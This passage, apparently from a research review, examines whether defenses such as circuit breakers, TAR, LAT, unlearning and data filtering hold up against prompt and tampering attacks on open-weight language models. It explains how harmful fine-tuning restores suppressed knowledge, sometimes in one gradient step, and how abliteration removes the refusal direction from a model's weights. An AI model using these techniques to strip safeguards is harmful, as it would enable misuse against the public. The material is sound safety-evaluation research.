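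Some figures in the paper's text do not match its tables. The text gives TAR's ASR after tampering as 61.7%, but the tables give 63.9%. The text also puts the rates for ordinary refusal training, RR and R2D2 above 77%, but the tables give 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. The text may be referring to an average, since the four models other than TAR average 77.5%. The text puts TAR's loss on MT-Bench at 1.7 points, while the scores in the table differ by 1.8, possibly because of rounding. The version that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the same mismatches.

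The tables agree with each other, so their figures are better to use. TAR has the lowest rate in either set of figures, but the gap between RR and the original Llama-3 depends more on which set is used. If the original's true rate were just above 77%, RR's disadvantage would be under eight points instead of 12.3.

### Why RR may have ended above the original model

Tamirisa and colleagues did not investigate why RR did worse than the model it came from. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true, but all are untested.

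RR may have left intact most of what the model uses to produce harmful answers. Its LoRA adapters stopped at layer 20, so the last 11 of the model's 32 layers are the same as in the original. Those layers may still be able to turn the original harmful activations into fluent text, and fine-tuning would then only have to restore the activations that reach them. This could explain why RR's protection disappeared, but if it were the only cause, RR should end up level with the original, not above it.

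RR may have ended higher because its training slightly weakened refusal, even though the retain set included refusals. Jailbreak tests might not detect this, because a model that failed to refuse would usually produce nonsense, and the jailbreak would still fail. Harmful fine-tuning could then make the output coherent again and expose the weaker refusals. Researchers could check for this by grading refusals separately from incoherent answers before the harmful fine-tuning.

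Another possible cause is the size of the first updates. A model that produces nonsense in place of a harmful answer probably gives the attacker's target answers a very low probability, so the fine-tuning loss would start high and its gradients could be large. Large early updates might damage refusals along with the rerouting, although the optimizer in these attacks rescales gradients, which would reduce the effect. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) analyzed how fast gradient descent lowers a harmful loss and concluded that a defense should keep the harmful gradients small, as well as making the loss curve much more steeply in some directions than in others. RR's objective includes neither property. Their proof assumes a loss that curves upward in every direction, which is not true of language models.

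The grader may also have made the difference look larger than it is, as Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench classifier seems to have done in Simko and colleagues' embedding attacks on the circuit-breaker model. Fine-tuning could have taught the RR model to begin a harmful answer without fully restoring its ability to finish one, in which case some of the 84.8% would be answers of little use to an attacker. The classifier could make the same mistake with the original Llama-3, but only RR is designed to produce text that breaks down partway.

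A result from another model suggests the pattern may not be specific to circuit breakers. Rosati and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training to refuse 10,000 harmful questions, then fine-tuned both it and the original on harmful answers. Under their weakest attack, the model with extra refusal training had a harmfulness score of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the original. Under the five stronger attacks, the two models' scores were within 0.03 of each other.

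The extra refusals and the attack used questions from the same dataset. The first round of training may therefore have made the model familiar with those questions, so that the attack only had to change the answers. RR could have had a similar effect, since it also trained the model on a large amount of harmful text. Testing this would require a control model trained on the same text without the rerouting loss.

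### What a controlled repeat would need

A fairer experiment would make several copies of one model: one left unchanged, one trained with each hardening method, and one given ordinary refusal training on the same harmful requests. The last copy would help separate the effect of a method from the effect of more safety data. Each hardened copy would also have to pass a jailbreak test before the harmful fine-tuning, to confirm that the hardening had worked.

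That check matters because a method's settings may not transfer between models. *HARC* (2026), a paper on another hardening method, describes an attempt to retrain circuit breakers on two models for an equal comparison. It reports that the recipe for Llama-3 trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, too weakly. The researchers more than tripled the constant α and the number of training steps, and quadrupled the batch size. Circuit breakers still reduced attack success only partly on Qwen, and did worse there than on Llama-3.1-8B. If fine-tuning then removed such a model's protection, the result would be weak evidence about circuit breakers that work as intended.

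The repeat would also need to measure harmfulness throughout the attack. Rosati and colleagues define resistance as the smallest number of training steps that takes a model past a chosen threshold of harm, and the defender wants that number to be as large as possible. Measuring ASR after 5, 10, 20, 50 and 170 steps, for example, would show whether RR delays an attacker even if it does not stop one.

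A reliable comparison would need several random seeds for both the hardening and the attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues ran the same 1,000-step attack five times on a TAR model trained to withhold biological knowledge, changing only the order of the examples, the loss followed a similar path for 500 steps and varied more after that. Evaluators should also tune the attack separately for each model, because a learning rate that works well on one may work poorly on another. TamperBench later retested RR with tuned attacks.

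Finally, the tests should include plain harmful requests. An attacker who has fine-tuned a model to comply doesn't need to add a jailbreak prompt, and some of those prompts might confuse the model. A second grader and a test of general ability after the attack would help distinguish useful harmful answers from broken ones. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, and recommends limiting claims to narrow, well-defined threat models. The 2024 experiment supports a claim of that kind, that RR did not reduce Llama-3-8B-Instruct's compliance after ten epochs of full fine-tuning on these 541 examples.

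## Does resistance to prompts predict resistance to tampering? A test with eleven attacks

In the 2024 comparison, only RR and the original Llama-3 formed a pair that isolated a jailbreak-hardening method. Che and colleagues tested many more models, all derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with both prompt and tampering attacks. They wanted to know how vulnerable the models were to tampering, and whether evaluators could use tampering tests to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. The second idea comes from safety engineering, where buildings must withstand several times their normal load. Che and colleagues say Meta reported no tampering attacks in its safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3, although it released the weights of both.

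### The models and the attacks

The larger of the two experiments tested knowledge rather than refusals. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose dangerous knowledge of biology, a process called unlearning, and measured the result with WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. This format avoids one problem with the earlier results for RR, because no grader has to decide whether a half-coherent answer counts as harmful.

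Che and colleagues trained models with eight methods, each using 1,600 passages of hazardous biology and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia. They saved eight copies at even intervals during each training run and have released the resulting 64 models. A TAR model from Tamirisa and colleagues brought the total to 65.

Two of the eight methods adapt jailbreak hardening to this new purpose. RR reroutes the activations for hazardous biology text. RMU + LAT adds LAT to random misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. RMU trains a few layers of the model to push its activations on dangerous text in a random direction, while a second loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. LAT disturbs the activations while the model trains on the dangerous text.

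RepNoise and TAR are designed to withstand fine-tuning. Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the model's loss on dangerous text relative to its loss on harmless text. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate someone who does not know the subject. PullBack & proJect (PB&J) projects the model's activations in a way that damages performance on dangerous text while changing other outputs as little as possible.

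Two of the five prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use gradients to search for token strings. BEAST searches without gradients, guided by the probability the model assigns to each string. An adapted version of PAIR produces a string to add to every question instead of rewriting each request. The fifth attack is a short prefix that the researchers wrote by hand. None of the unlearning methods used these attacks in training.

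Two of the six tampering attacks add a limited disturbance without changing the weights, one to the input embeddings and the other to the activations at an early layer. The third, pruning, removes the 15% of weights that rank lowest on a simple measure of importance. The fourth, benign fine-tuning, trains a LoRA adapter on Wikipedia text. The last two fine-tune the model on biology text, one through LoRA and the other across all the weights. Some runs used hazardous biology data and others non-hazardous, but this report calls both attacks harmful fine-tuning because their purpose is to restore the dangerous knowledge.

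Each attack had to find a single change that worked for every question, because a prompt tailored to one question could force the model to print the correct letter whether or not it knew the answer. This rule makes the results easier to interpret, but it handicaps prompt attackers, who can normally tailor a prompt to each request. The gap between prompt attacks and tampering may therefore be somewhat smaller in practice than in this experiment.

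### How much knowledge the attacks restored

For each method, the researchers reported detailed results for the copy with the highest unlearning score. The score rewards a loss of dangerous knowledge and penalizes a loss of general ability:

score = ([W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) / (W(M) − 0.25).

M is the original model and M′ the unlearned one. W is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. U is a weighted average of scores on MMLU, AGIEval (an exam-based test), and MT-Bench, which counts for half. The final score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that can only guess on the biology questions but has lost nothing else.

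RR had the highest score. It lowered W by 0.44 and U by about 0.01, which gives (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96.

The table shows WMDP accuracy in percent before and after the most effective attack of each kind. The last two columns show the share of lost accuracy that the attack recovered, which is the rise in accuracy under attack divided by the gap between the unlearned model's accuracy and the original model's 70%.

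| Method | MT-Bench | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by prompts | Recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.8 | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | – |
| RR | 7.6 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 5% | 91% |
| ELM | 7.6 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 30% | 102% |
| PB&J | 7.8 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 3% | 85% |
| RMU | 6.8 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 18% | 70% |
| RepNoise | 7.1 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 2% | 88% |
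| RMU + LAT | 7.1 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 18% | 84% |
| GradDiff | 1.3 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 4% | 93% |
| TAR | 1.2 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 2% | 19% |

The best of five prompt attacks restored about 5% of the accuracy that RR had suppressed, and the best tampering attack restored about 91%. The rise in accuracy from 26% to 28% under prompt attacks is close to noise, since the test has about 1,200 questions and 28% is the highest of five results. An evaluator who had run only the prompt attacks could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

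Fine-tuning on biology text probably restored the models' knowledge of these facts instead of teaching them afresh. The best tampering attack raised the original model's accuracy by only one point, from 70% to 71%, so the attacks taught it very little. The same kinds of attack raised RR's accuracy by 40 points, and most of that gain must come from knowledge that RR still held.

Resistance to prompts also predicted poorly which methods would better resist tampering. Prompts raised the scores of RepNoise, PB&J and RR by only one or two points, but tampering raised them by between 33 and 40. RMU's score rose by eight points under prompts and 31 under tampering, the smallest tampering rise among the six methods whose models could still hold a conversation. Across those six, the correlation between the two rises is 0.47, but it drops to −0.65 without ELM, which did worst on both. Six methods are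 too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

RMU and RMU + LAT are the closest to a like-for-like test of latent adversarial training (LAT). They used the same layers, data and main training settings, and differed in whether LAT disturbed the activations. The best tampering attack raised accuracy by 31 points to 57% for RMU, and by 32 points to 64% for RMU + LAT, which had started six points higher. LAT therefore did not reduce the damage from tampering in this experiment.

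However, the comparison is a weak test of whether protection against prompts carries over to tampering, because LAT gave hardly any protection against prompts here either. The best prompt attack raised accuracy by eight points for RMU and seven for RMU + LAT. The selection rule may also have affected the result, because each method's best copy was chosen separately and could have come from a different stage of training.

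TAR resisted tampering far better than the others, but it scored only 1.2 on MT-Bench, where the lowest possible score is 1. Che and colleagues found that the TAR and GradDiff models often struggled to write fluent text, so they considered TAR's resistance unremarkable. Their result applies to TAR for unlearning, not to the refusal version, which had scored far better on MT-Bench.

### Recovery in a single gradient step

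Harmful fine-tuning caused most of these collapses. A single gradient step on a batch of 64 passages raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The passages came from WMDP's collection of non-hazardous biology, so the attacker did not need dangerous text. One update on harmless passages could hardly have taught a model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, which is further evidence that the knowledge was still in the models.

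Every method that preserved general ability lost more than 30 points to at least one attack. For TAR, one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy by more than ten points. The table shows a rise of eight, perhaps because the researchers averaged some of their fine-tuning results. If so, the tampering column understates the effect of the strongest attack.

The paper's descriptions of the attacks do not fully agree. According to the main text, all the fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 gradient steps and used at most 128 examples. But the appendix lists four attacks on the unlearned models that used 400 examples. One ran for 25 steps, and the other three, including the benign fine-tuning, ran for 50. The 25-step entry may be an error, because two epochs over 400 examples in batches of 16 would take 50 steps.

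Because of this discrepancy, some figures in the table may come from attacks of more than 16 steps. The discrepancy does not affect the single-step result, and even 50 steps is a short attack. Researchers have run much longer relearning attacks on models of this kind.

Fine-tuning needed far less computation than the automated prompt searches. GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes through the model to produce its strings, while BEAST took 630. The researchers counted between 1 and 16 forward passes, and as many backward passes, for each fine-tuning attack, though the longer attacks in the appendix would have needed more. These counts are only a rough measure of computation, since a pass over a large batch of long passages takes more than a pass over one short prompt.

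The researchers also suspected that the change in the rank of a model's activations on dangerous text (the number of independent directions those activations occupy) might distinguish durable removal from fragile suppression. The change did not correlate with how well a model withstood attack.

### Which attacks succeed on the same models

Che and colleagues used results for 65 models to test whether a model that is weak against one attack tends to be weak against another. For each pair of attacks, they calculated the correlation between the rises in WMDP accuracy that the two attacks caused. Correlations between prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. A model that was vulnerable to GCG was usually also vulnerable to the hand-written prefix, even though the two look nothing alike. Correlations involving tampering attacks, including those between two tampering attacks, varied more and were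 generally weaker.

The researchers then used principal component analysis, a method for summarizing many related measurements with a few numbers. They put the results in a table B with one row per model and one column per attack, subtracted averages, and gave models with higher unlearning scores more weight. The first principal component is the mix of attacks v, scaled to length 1, that maximizes

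‖Bv‖²,

which is the variation among models along that mix. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the first, and so on. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation across the eleven attacks, so three numbers per model are enough to reconstruct most of its results.

Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. The evidence for that is limited because nearly all of the 65 models are successive copies from eight training runs, so they are not independent cases. An early copy has lost little of its knowledge, so no attack can restore much, and this alone would make the attacks' results correlate. The weighting reduces this effect, but it also gives very little influence to TAR, the one method that withstood most fine-tuning.

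The first component separates the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. A model's weakness to prompts therefore correlates more with its weakness to disturbed activations, pruning and benign fine-tuning than with its weakness to harmful fine-tuning.

A second analysis, hierarchical clustering, gave similar results. This method starts with each attack in its own group and repeatedly merges the groups whose results are most alike. Attacks with similar algorithms tended to group together, but pruning and benign fine-tuning fell in the same group as the prompt attacks that do not use gradients. The two harmful fine-tuning attacks differed from each other more than the prompt attacks differed from the attacks on activations.

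Benign fine-tuning resembles a prompt attack more than it resembles harmful fine-tuning, even though the two kinds of fine-tuning use almost the same procedure. A plausible reason, which the paper does not test, is that benign fine-tuning and pruning change the weights without targeting the suppressed knowledge. They succeed only if the suppression is fragile enough for unrelated changes to break it, and an unusual prompt can probably break such fragile suppression too. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model on biology text, so it can undo even suppression that withstands unrelated changes.

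In these experiments, the models that resisted prompts better also tended to keep the knowledge suppressed after benign fine-tuning, which matters for customers who fine-tune a model on harmless data. But the experiments tested unlearning, so the same may not hold for refusals, and the benign fine-tuning was mild, at only 50 steps on Wikipedia text.

### Nine models trained to refuse or comply

The second experiment, on refusals, used StrongREJECT to score nine public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on their answers to harmful requests. Che and colleagues included the original model, RR, TAR's refusal version, and two models from Sheshadri and colleagues, one with LAT and a control with refusal training alone. Three others had different kinds of refusal training, including DeRTa, which learned to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. The ninth had been trained to comply with any request.

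The harmful fine-tuning attacks used 16 or 64 examples of compliance and ran for 2 to 16 gradient steps. Fine-tuning jailbroke all eight safety-tuned models, including RR, the LAT model and its control.

This partly fills a gap left by Tamirisa and colleagues, who had measured RR only at the end of much longer attacks. RR gave more harmful answers within 16 steps, though the results do not show that 16 steps removed all of its protection.

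Prompt attacks and tampering attacks showed no clear correlation. The experiment could easily have missed a real one, because with only nine models a correlation must exceed about 0.67, in either direction, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. One of the nine was the compliant model, which behaved unlike the rest because it had almost no refusals left to remove. The result doesn't support the idea that prompt resistance predicts resistance to tampering, but it cannot rule out a moderate relationship. Principal component analysis found that three components covered 96% of the variation, but with only nine models this figure is even less informative than the 89% for unlearning.

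### A bound that works in one direction

Although the success of prompts and of harmful fine-tuning was poorly correlated in places, fine-tuning almost always raised harm at least as much as prompts did. In the unlearning experiment, the largest rise in harm from fine-tuning was at least as large as the largest rise from any tested prompt for 64 of the 65 models. The same was true for eight of the nine models in the refusal experiment, and the exception was the model that already complied with everything.

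This supports using tampering to estimate an upper limit on the risk from prompts. If T ≥ P and evaluators find that T is small, then P must be small too. A company that never intends to release its weights could fine-tune a private copy as a stress test. If the copy resisted, the company could be more confident that the model would resist prompts it had not tried. In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argued on similar grounds that safety researchers should prioritize resistance to tampering as a step toward wider robustness.

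The limit is an observed pattern that isn't mathematically guaranteed, so the researchers tested it against prompt attacks from outside their usual collection. The UK AI Security Institute supplied a private attack that only its own staff among the authors could see. Harmful fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. On the refusal models, the researchers also tried Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. The success rates of Cascade and the single-turn tampering attacks were correlated, but the tampering attacks did not generally exceed Cascade's success. An evaluator who used T as an upper limit would therefore have underestimated Cascade.

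Tampering results can also help predict how well prompt attacks will work, even if they don't set a limit on it. Che and colleagues trained linear models to predict the success of the best prompt attack from the results of a few other attacks, then tested the models on unlearning methods left out of the training data. With four attacks as inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks and 0.77 when they didn't. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of prompt attacks' average success.

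The predictions carried over less well to the Institute's own evaluation of biological capabilities, whose scores had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP scores. After the researchers accounted for that correlation, success on WMDP only weakly predicted the Institute's results for most tampering attacks; the exceptions were pruning and benign fine-tuning. Every model in both experiments came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the order of P and T could differ in other model families.

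Even where the limit holds, it can be very loose. Harmful fine-tuning raised RR's score on WMDP to 66%, while the best prompt attack reached 28%. A company that offered RR only through a chat service would greatly overestimate the risk from the prompts in this experiment if it judged RR by the fine-tuning result. A high T is therefore a reason for caution about prompts, but it isn't evidence that a working jailbreak prompt exists.

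The same inequality gives no upper limit on tampering. If T ≥ P, T can be anything from P up to complete recovery, even when P is small. PB&J had a P of one point and a T of 33, with general ability almost unchanged, so a developer who tested it only with these prompts would have had no warning of what someone could restore after downloading the weights.

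## Relearning knowledge that hardening was meant to remove

When Che and colleagues added LAT to RMU, the combination resisted tampering no better than RMU alone. Sheshadri and colleagues, who introduced this form of LAT, had earlier reported that it made removed knowledge harder to relearn (to restore by retraining the model on the suppressed subject), but their figures support a narrower conclusion. A later experiment used attacks 500 times as long and compared models hardened with LAT or circuit breakers with models that had never learned the subject.

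### Relearning from two examples

Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with two methods of removing dangerous knowledge from Zephyr 7B, RMU and gradient ascent (GA). GA trains the model to give dangerous text a low probability. Both methods used WMDP's collections of biology and computer-security text.

To test relearning, the researchers picked two examples at random from the relevant collection and fine-tuned the model on that pair for up to 20 steps. They measured WMDP accuracy after 5, 10 and 20 steps and kept the highest score. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent.

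| Method | MMLU | Biology before | Biology after | Security before | Security after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9 | 62.5 | – | 43.2 | – |
| GA | 48.0 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 |
| GA + LAT | 56.6 | 26.9 | 55.4 | 29.6 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 59.2 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 28.4 | 35.0 |
| RMU + LAT | 58.0 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 24.4 | 31.0 |

Relearning restored an average of 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with it, and Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. But relearning raised accuracy by about the same amount in both cases, an average of 15.7 percentage points without LAT and 15.9 with it. The restored share was smaller with LAT because LAT had removed more knowledge, so a similar gain made up less of the loss.

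LAT still passes the first test of protection, since the LAT models scored between 2 and 8 points lower after the same attack. The evidence is thin, because each model had only three runs and none of the four gaps is as large as twice its standard error, although all four are in LAT's favor. LAT's clearest benefit came before any attack, when adding it to gradient ascent removed more biology knowledge and did much less damage to general ability.

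The experiment doesn't show whether LAT slows an attacker, because the researchers reported only the best of three checkpoints and did not vary the number of examples. The attack was also weak. Che and colleagues used more examples and a different base model, and found no advantage for LAT after tampering. LAT's lower starting score may therefore stop mattering as the attack gets stronger.

The same paper describes a third removal experiment, on Llama-2-7B-Chat's knowledge of the Harry Potter books, which tested the model only with prompts. LAT helped, lowering the model's familiarity score under jailbreak prompts from 0.066 to 0.034, compared with 0.463 for the original model. When the prompt included a summary of the books, LAT lowered the score from 0.116 to 0.039. MMLU fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

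### Models that never learned the subject

All these methods start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed biology text from the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. They compared this approach with RR and RR with LAT. Stephen Casper led the work on those comparisons and had also co-supervised the LAT paper, so the team had little reason to make LAT look bad.

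The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and instructions. A filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, most of them technical terms from virology and related fields. The "strong" filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the web text and 9% of the final mixture. The "weak" filter also dropped all flagged web text, but in the final phase it restored flagged documents that a small classifier classified as harmless. The models otherwise had the same design and training settings, so differences between them should come from the data.

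O'Brien and colleagues also made WMDP's biology test stricter after finding that a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. Their multiple-choice version leaves out 405 items that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. Their second version is a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options together and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

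The model page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists the scores before any attack, shown here in percent. General ability is the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Unfiltered + RR | 29.5 | 29.1 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered + RR + LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 56.4 |
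| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Weak filter + RR | 25.5 | 26.8 | 56.5 |
| Weak filter + RR + LAT | 30.0 | 23.9 | 58.0 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Strong filter + RR | 25.0 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| Strong filter + RR + LAT | 27.8 | 24.0 | 56.6 |

On these figures alone, RR with LAT looks at least as good as filtering. It matches the strong filter on the cloze test and beats it on multiple choice. A developer can also add it to a finished model without repeating pretraining.

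### The same defenses under attack

RR resisted prompt attacks that included 16 solved questions as examples better than filtering did, but filtering did better on average against a version of GCG that searched for a single prefix to put before every question. RR with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks more strongly than RR alone. Adding RR, with or without LAT, to a filtered model made it more resistant to the solved-example attack and left the GCG results about the same.

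O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 24,453 biology papers from WMDP's collection, the source of the test questions. Each attack was two passes through the papers, or about 10,000 gradient steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. Each run took about 17 hours on two data-center GPUs. Among the earlier studies they compared, the longest attack ran for 3,000 steps, and Sheshadri and colleagues' ran for 20.

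EleutherAI's blog summary, *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the RR model's score returned to the unfiltered model's level after only minor tampering. The filtered models' scores also rose during fine-tuning, but were still noticeably below that level at the end. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood attacks more than ten times as long as those withstood by RR or RR with LAT. Adding either method to a filtered model improved its resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all.

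Harmless data was enough to undo the hardening. When the researchers repeated the procedure with Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers, RR and RR with LAT both quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Che and colleagues ran benign fine-tuning for only 50 steps, so their results may overstate how safe hardened models are for ordinary customization.

Among the tampering attacks, hardening did better than filtering only against those on the activations. RR with LAT resisted these attacks best on the multiple-choice test, while filtering resisted them best on the cloze test. The researchers suspect that the attacks relied on general tricks for picking the right option, since they failed against the filtered models when the models could not compare the options. Combining filtering with RR or RR with LAT gave more resistance to these attacks than filtering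 alone.

### Hidden and absent knowledge

A model that scores 25% on WMDP may lack the knowledge, or it may hold the knowledge in its weights and fail to use it. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. If RR and LAT work this way, the knowledge is still in the weights. A filtered model should have little of it there, because its training data contained so little of the relevant text.

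A failed prompt attack is consistent with both explanations. The attacker has to find an input that makes the model produce the answer with its existing weights, and that search can fail even when the weights still contain the answer. One reason, according to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of unlearning methods that redirect a model's activations, is that the altered activations probably give GCG uninformative gradients.

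A model that never learned a fact has to get it from the attacker's data, but if the weights already hold many facts, fine-tuning can change whatever is blocking them, and the model may recover them together, even from text that mentions none of them. The speed of recovery is therefore evidence about what the weights already held. Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles raised the RR model's scores but not the filtered models', so the RR model must already have held most of what it recovered.

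Fine-tuning on biology papers could raise a model's score by teaching it the answers. The filtered models had seen little of this material before, so their slow improvement gives a rough idea of how fast a model of this size learns it. The RR model's score rises much faster, so it is probably recovering knowledge it already had.

Filtered models might also have scored low simply because filtering had left them unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed close to ten. Some relevant knowledge probably still got through the filter. The keyword list caught 98% of the dangerous documents in a test set, but most of those were scientific papers or a language model's rewrites of them,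 so the list may miss more on the open web.

A model may still have the suppressed knowledge even if harmless fine-tuning does not bring it back. In *Beyond Forgetting*, fine-tuning on unrelated text failed to restore the knowledge, but a few relevant examples restored it fully. Attacks aimed at biology also restored knowledge of computer security, which is hard to explain as new learning. A convincing test therefore needs to include fine-tuning on relevant data as well as harmless data.

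A model may be able to resist relearning even when the text was in its training data. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that keep knowledge of a subject in a separable component, called a sink, which a developer can suppress. One such model, with its Harry Potter sink suppressed, resisted relearning when fine-tuned on part of the books. The same attack reversed the effect of NPO, a standard unlearning method, within ten steps.

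### Limits of filtering

Filtering delays but does not stop an attacker who has good data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. Their attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the models' training data. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. It is unknown how much an attacker would need to spend on data that is actually dangerous.

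For the 2026 conference version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also attacked the filtered model with 80,000 of the documents that the filter had removed, choosing those their classifier rated most relevant. These restored less knowledge than the same number of tokens from WMDP's papers, and the model remained resistant. The researchers expect that an attacker with all the removed documents would do better.

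A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and near the unfiltered model's score with it. Filtered models with RR or RR with LAT resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer, which is an advantage over filtering alone in a chat service that can search the web. But none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by the same test with the abstracts, so an attacker who has the weights can remove RR and then supply the text.

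Only developers who train a model from scratch can filter its pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues used a computing contract worth $476,000 for their pretraining runs. Their models were small and had no chat training, and the unfiltered one knew only a moderate amount of the biology. They leave larger models to future work. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

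Filtering training data may not make a model's refusals harder to remove. Other researchers had trained models on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and O'Brien and colleagues found that such models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a filter can keep out specialist facts because those facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency to try to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering could limit what a fine-tuned model can explain, but it could not keep the model refusing harmful requests.

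## Editing refusal out of the weights

An attacker who only wants to remove a model's refusals may not need to fine-tune it. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in activation space, and anyone who has the weights can edit them to remove that direction. Some models trained to resist jailbreaks withstand this edit much better than ordinary models.

### The refusal direction

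In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 chat models on harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they averaged the activations on each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector r, the refusal direction. Different layers and token positions give different candidates, so they kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models answered harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

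Abliteration makes the removal permanent. Parts of the model write their results to the residual stream through weight matrices, and the edit replaces each such matrix W with

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The product r̂ᵀW measures how strongly each column of W writes along the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that part. The edited matrix can still write in every other direction. The effect is the same as removing the direction from the activations every time the model runs, so tests of either attack are informative about both.

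Abliteration needs no training because the attacker gets r by running the model and averaging its activations, and the rest is matrix arithmetic. The attacker needs only requests, not the examples of harmful answers that fine-tuning requires. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5. In the largest model of each family, the edit changed MMLU scores by at most 1.4 points. The attack succeeded on 79.2% of HarmBench requests for Qwen 7B, an Alibaba model. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 22.6% with Meta's default safety instructions in the prompt and 79.9% without them, and an attacker who holds the weights can leave those instructions out.

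Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Steering a model along any of them had a similar effect, but parts of the refusal mechanism remained after ablation.

Unhardened models also differ in how well they withstand the edit. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares newer open models with their predecessors. After direction-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate was higher than its predecessor's by 36.9 percentage points in OLMo, 10.7 in Qwen and 4.7 in Gemma, but 1.2 points lower in Mistral Small. The uncertainty is about 15 points either way, so only the OLMo difference is clear.

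### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Jailbreak prompts may work by suppressing the same direction that abliteration removes. Arditi and colleagues found that adding one optimized suffix to harmful requests made a small Qwen model's activations along this direction similar to those on harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) extended this to three models and four kinds of jailbreak, including GCG and PAIR. All four shifted activations away from the refusal direction far more than chance would predict. Resetting the activations along that direction to their usual level for harmful requests mostly stopped the jailbreaks from working. The reset is weaker evidence than the shift, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless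 requests, so the reset might have blocked a jailbreak that worked in some other way.

If prompts and weight edits both work by suppressing this direction, a model that can refuse without it should resist both. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) is an attempt to produce such a model. For a harmful request x with refusal c, and a harmless request u with helpful answer a, it minimizes

L = −p log P(c | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(c | x) − log P(a | u),

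where p is how often training removes the direction. The direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps. It needs only half as many forward passes again as ordinary refusal training, whereas R2D2 needs 2,566 times as many.

The table shows attack success rates in percent for versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three graders. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains the model on perturbed input embeddings.

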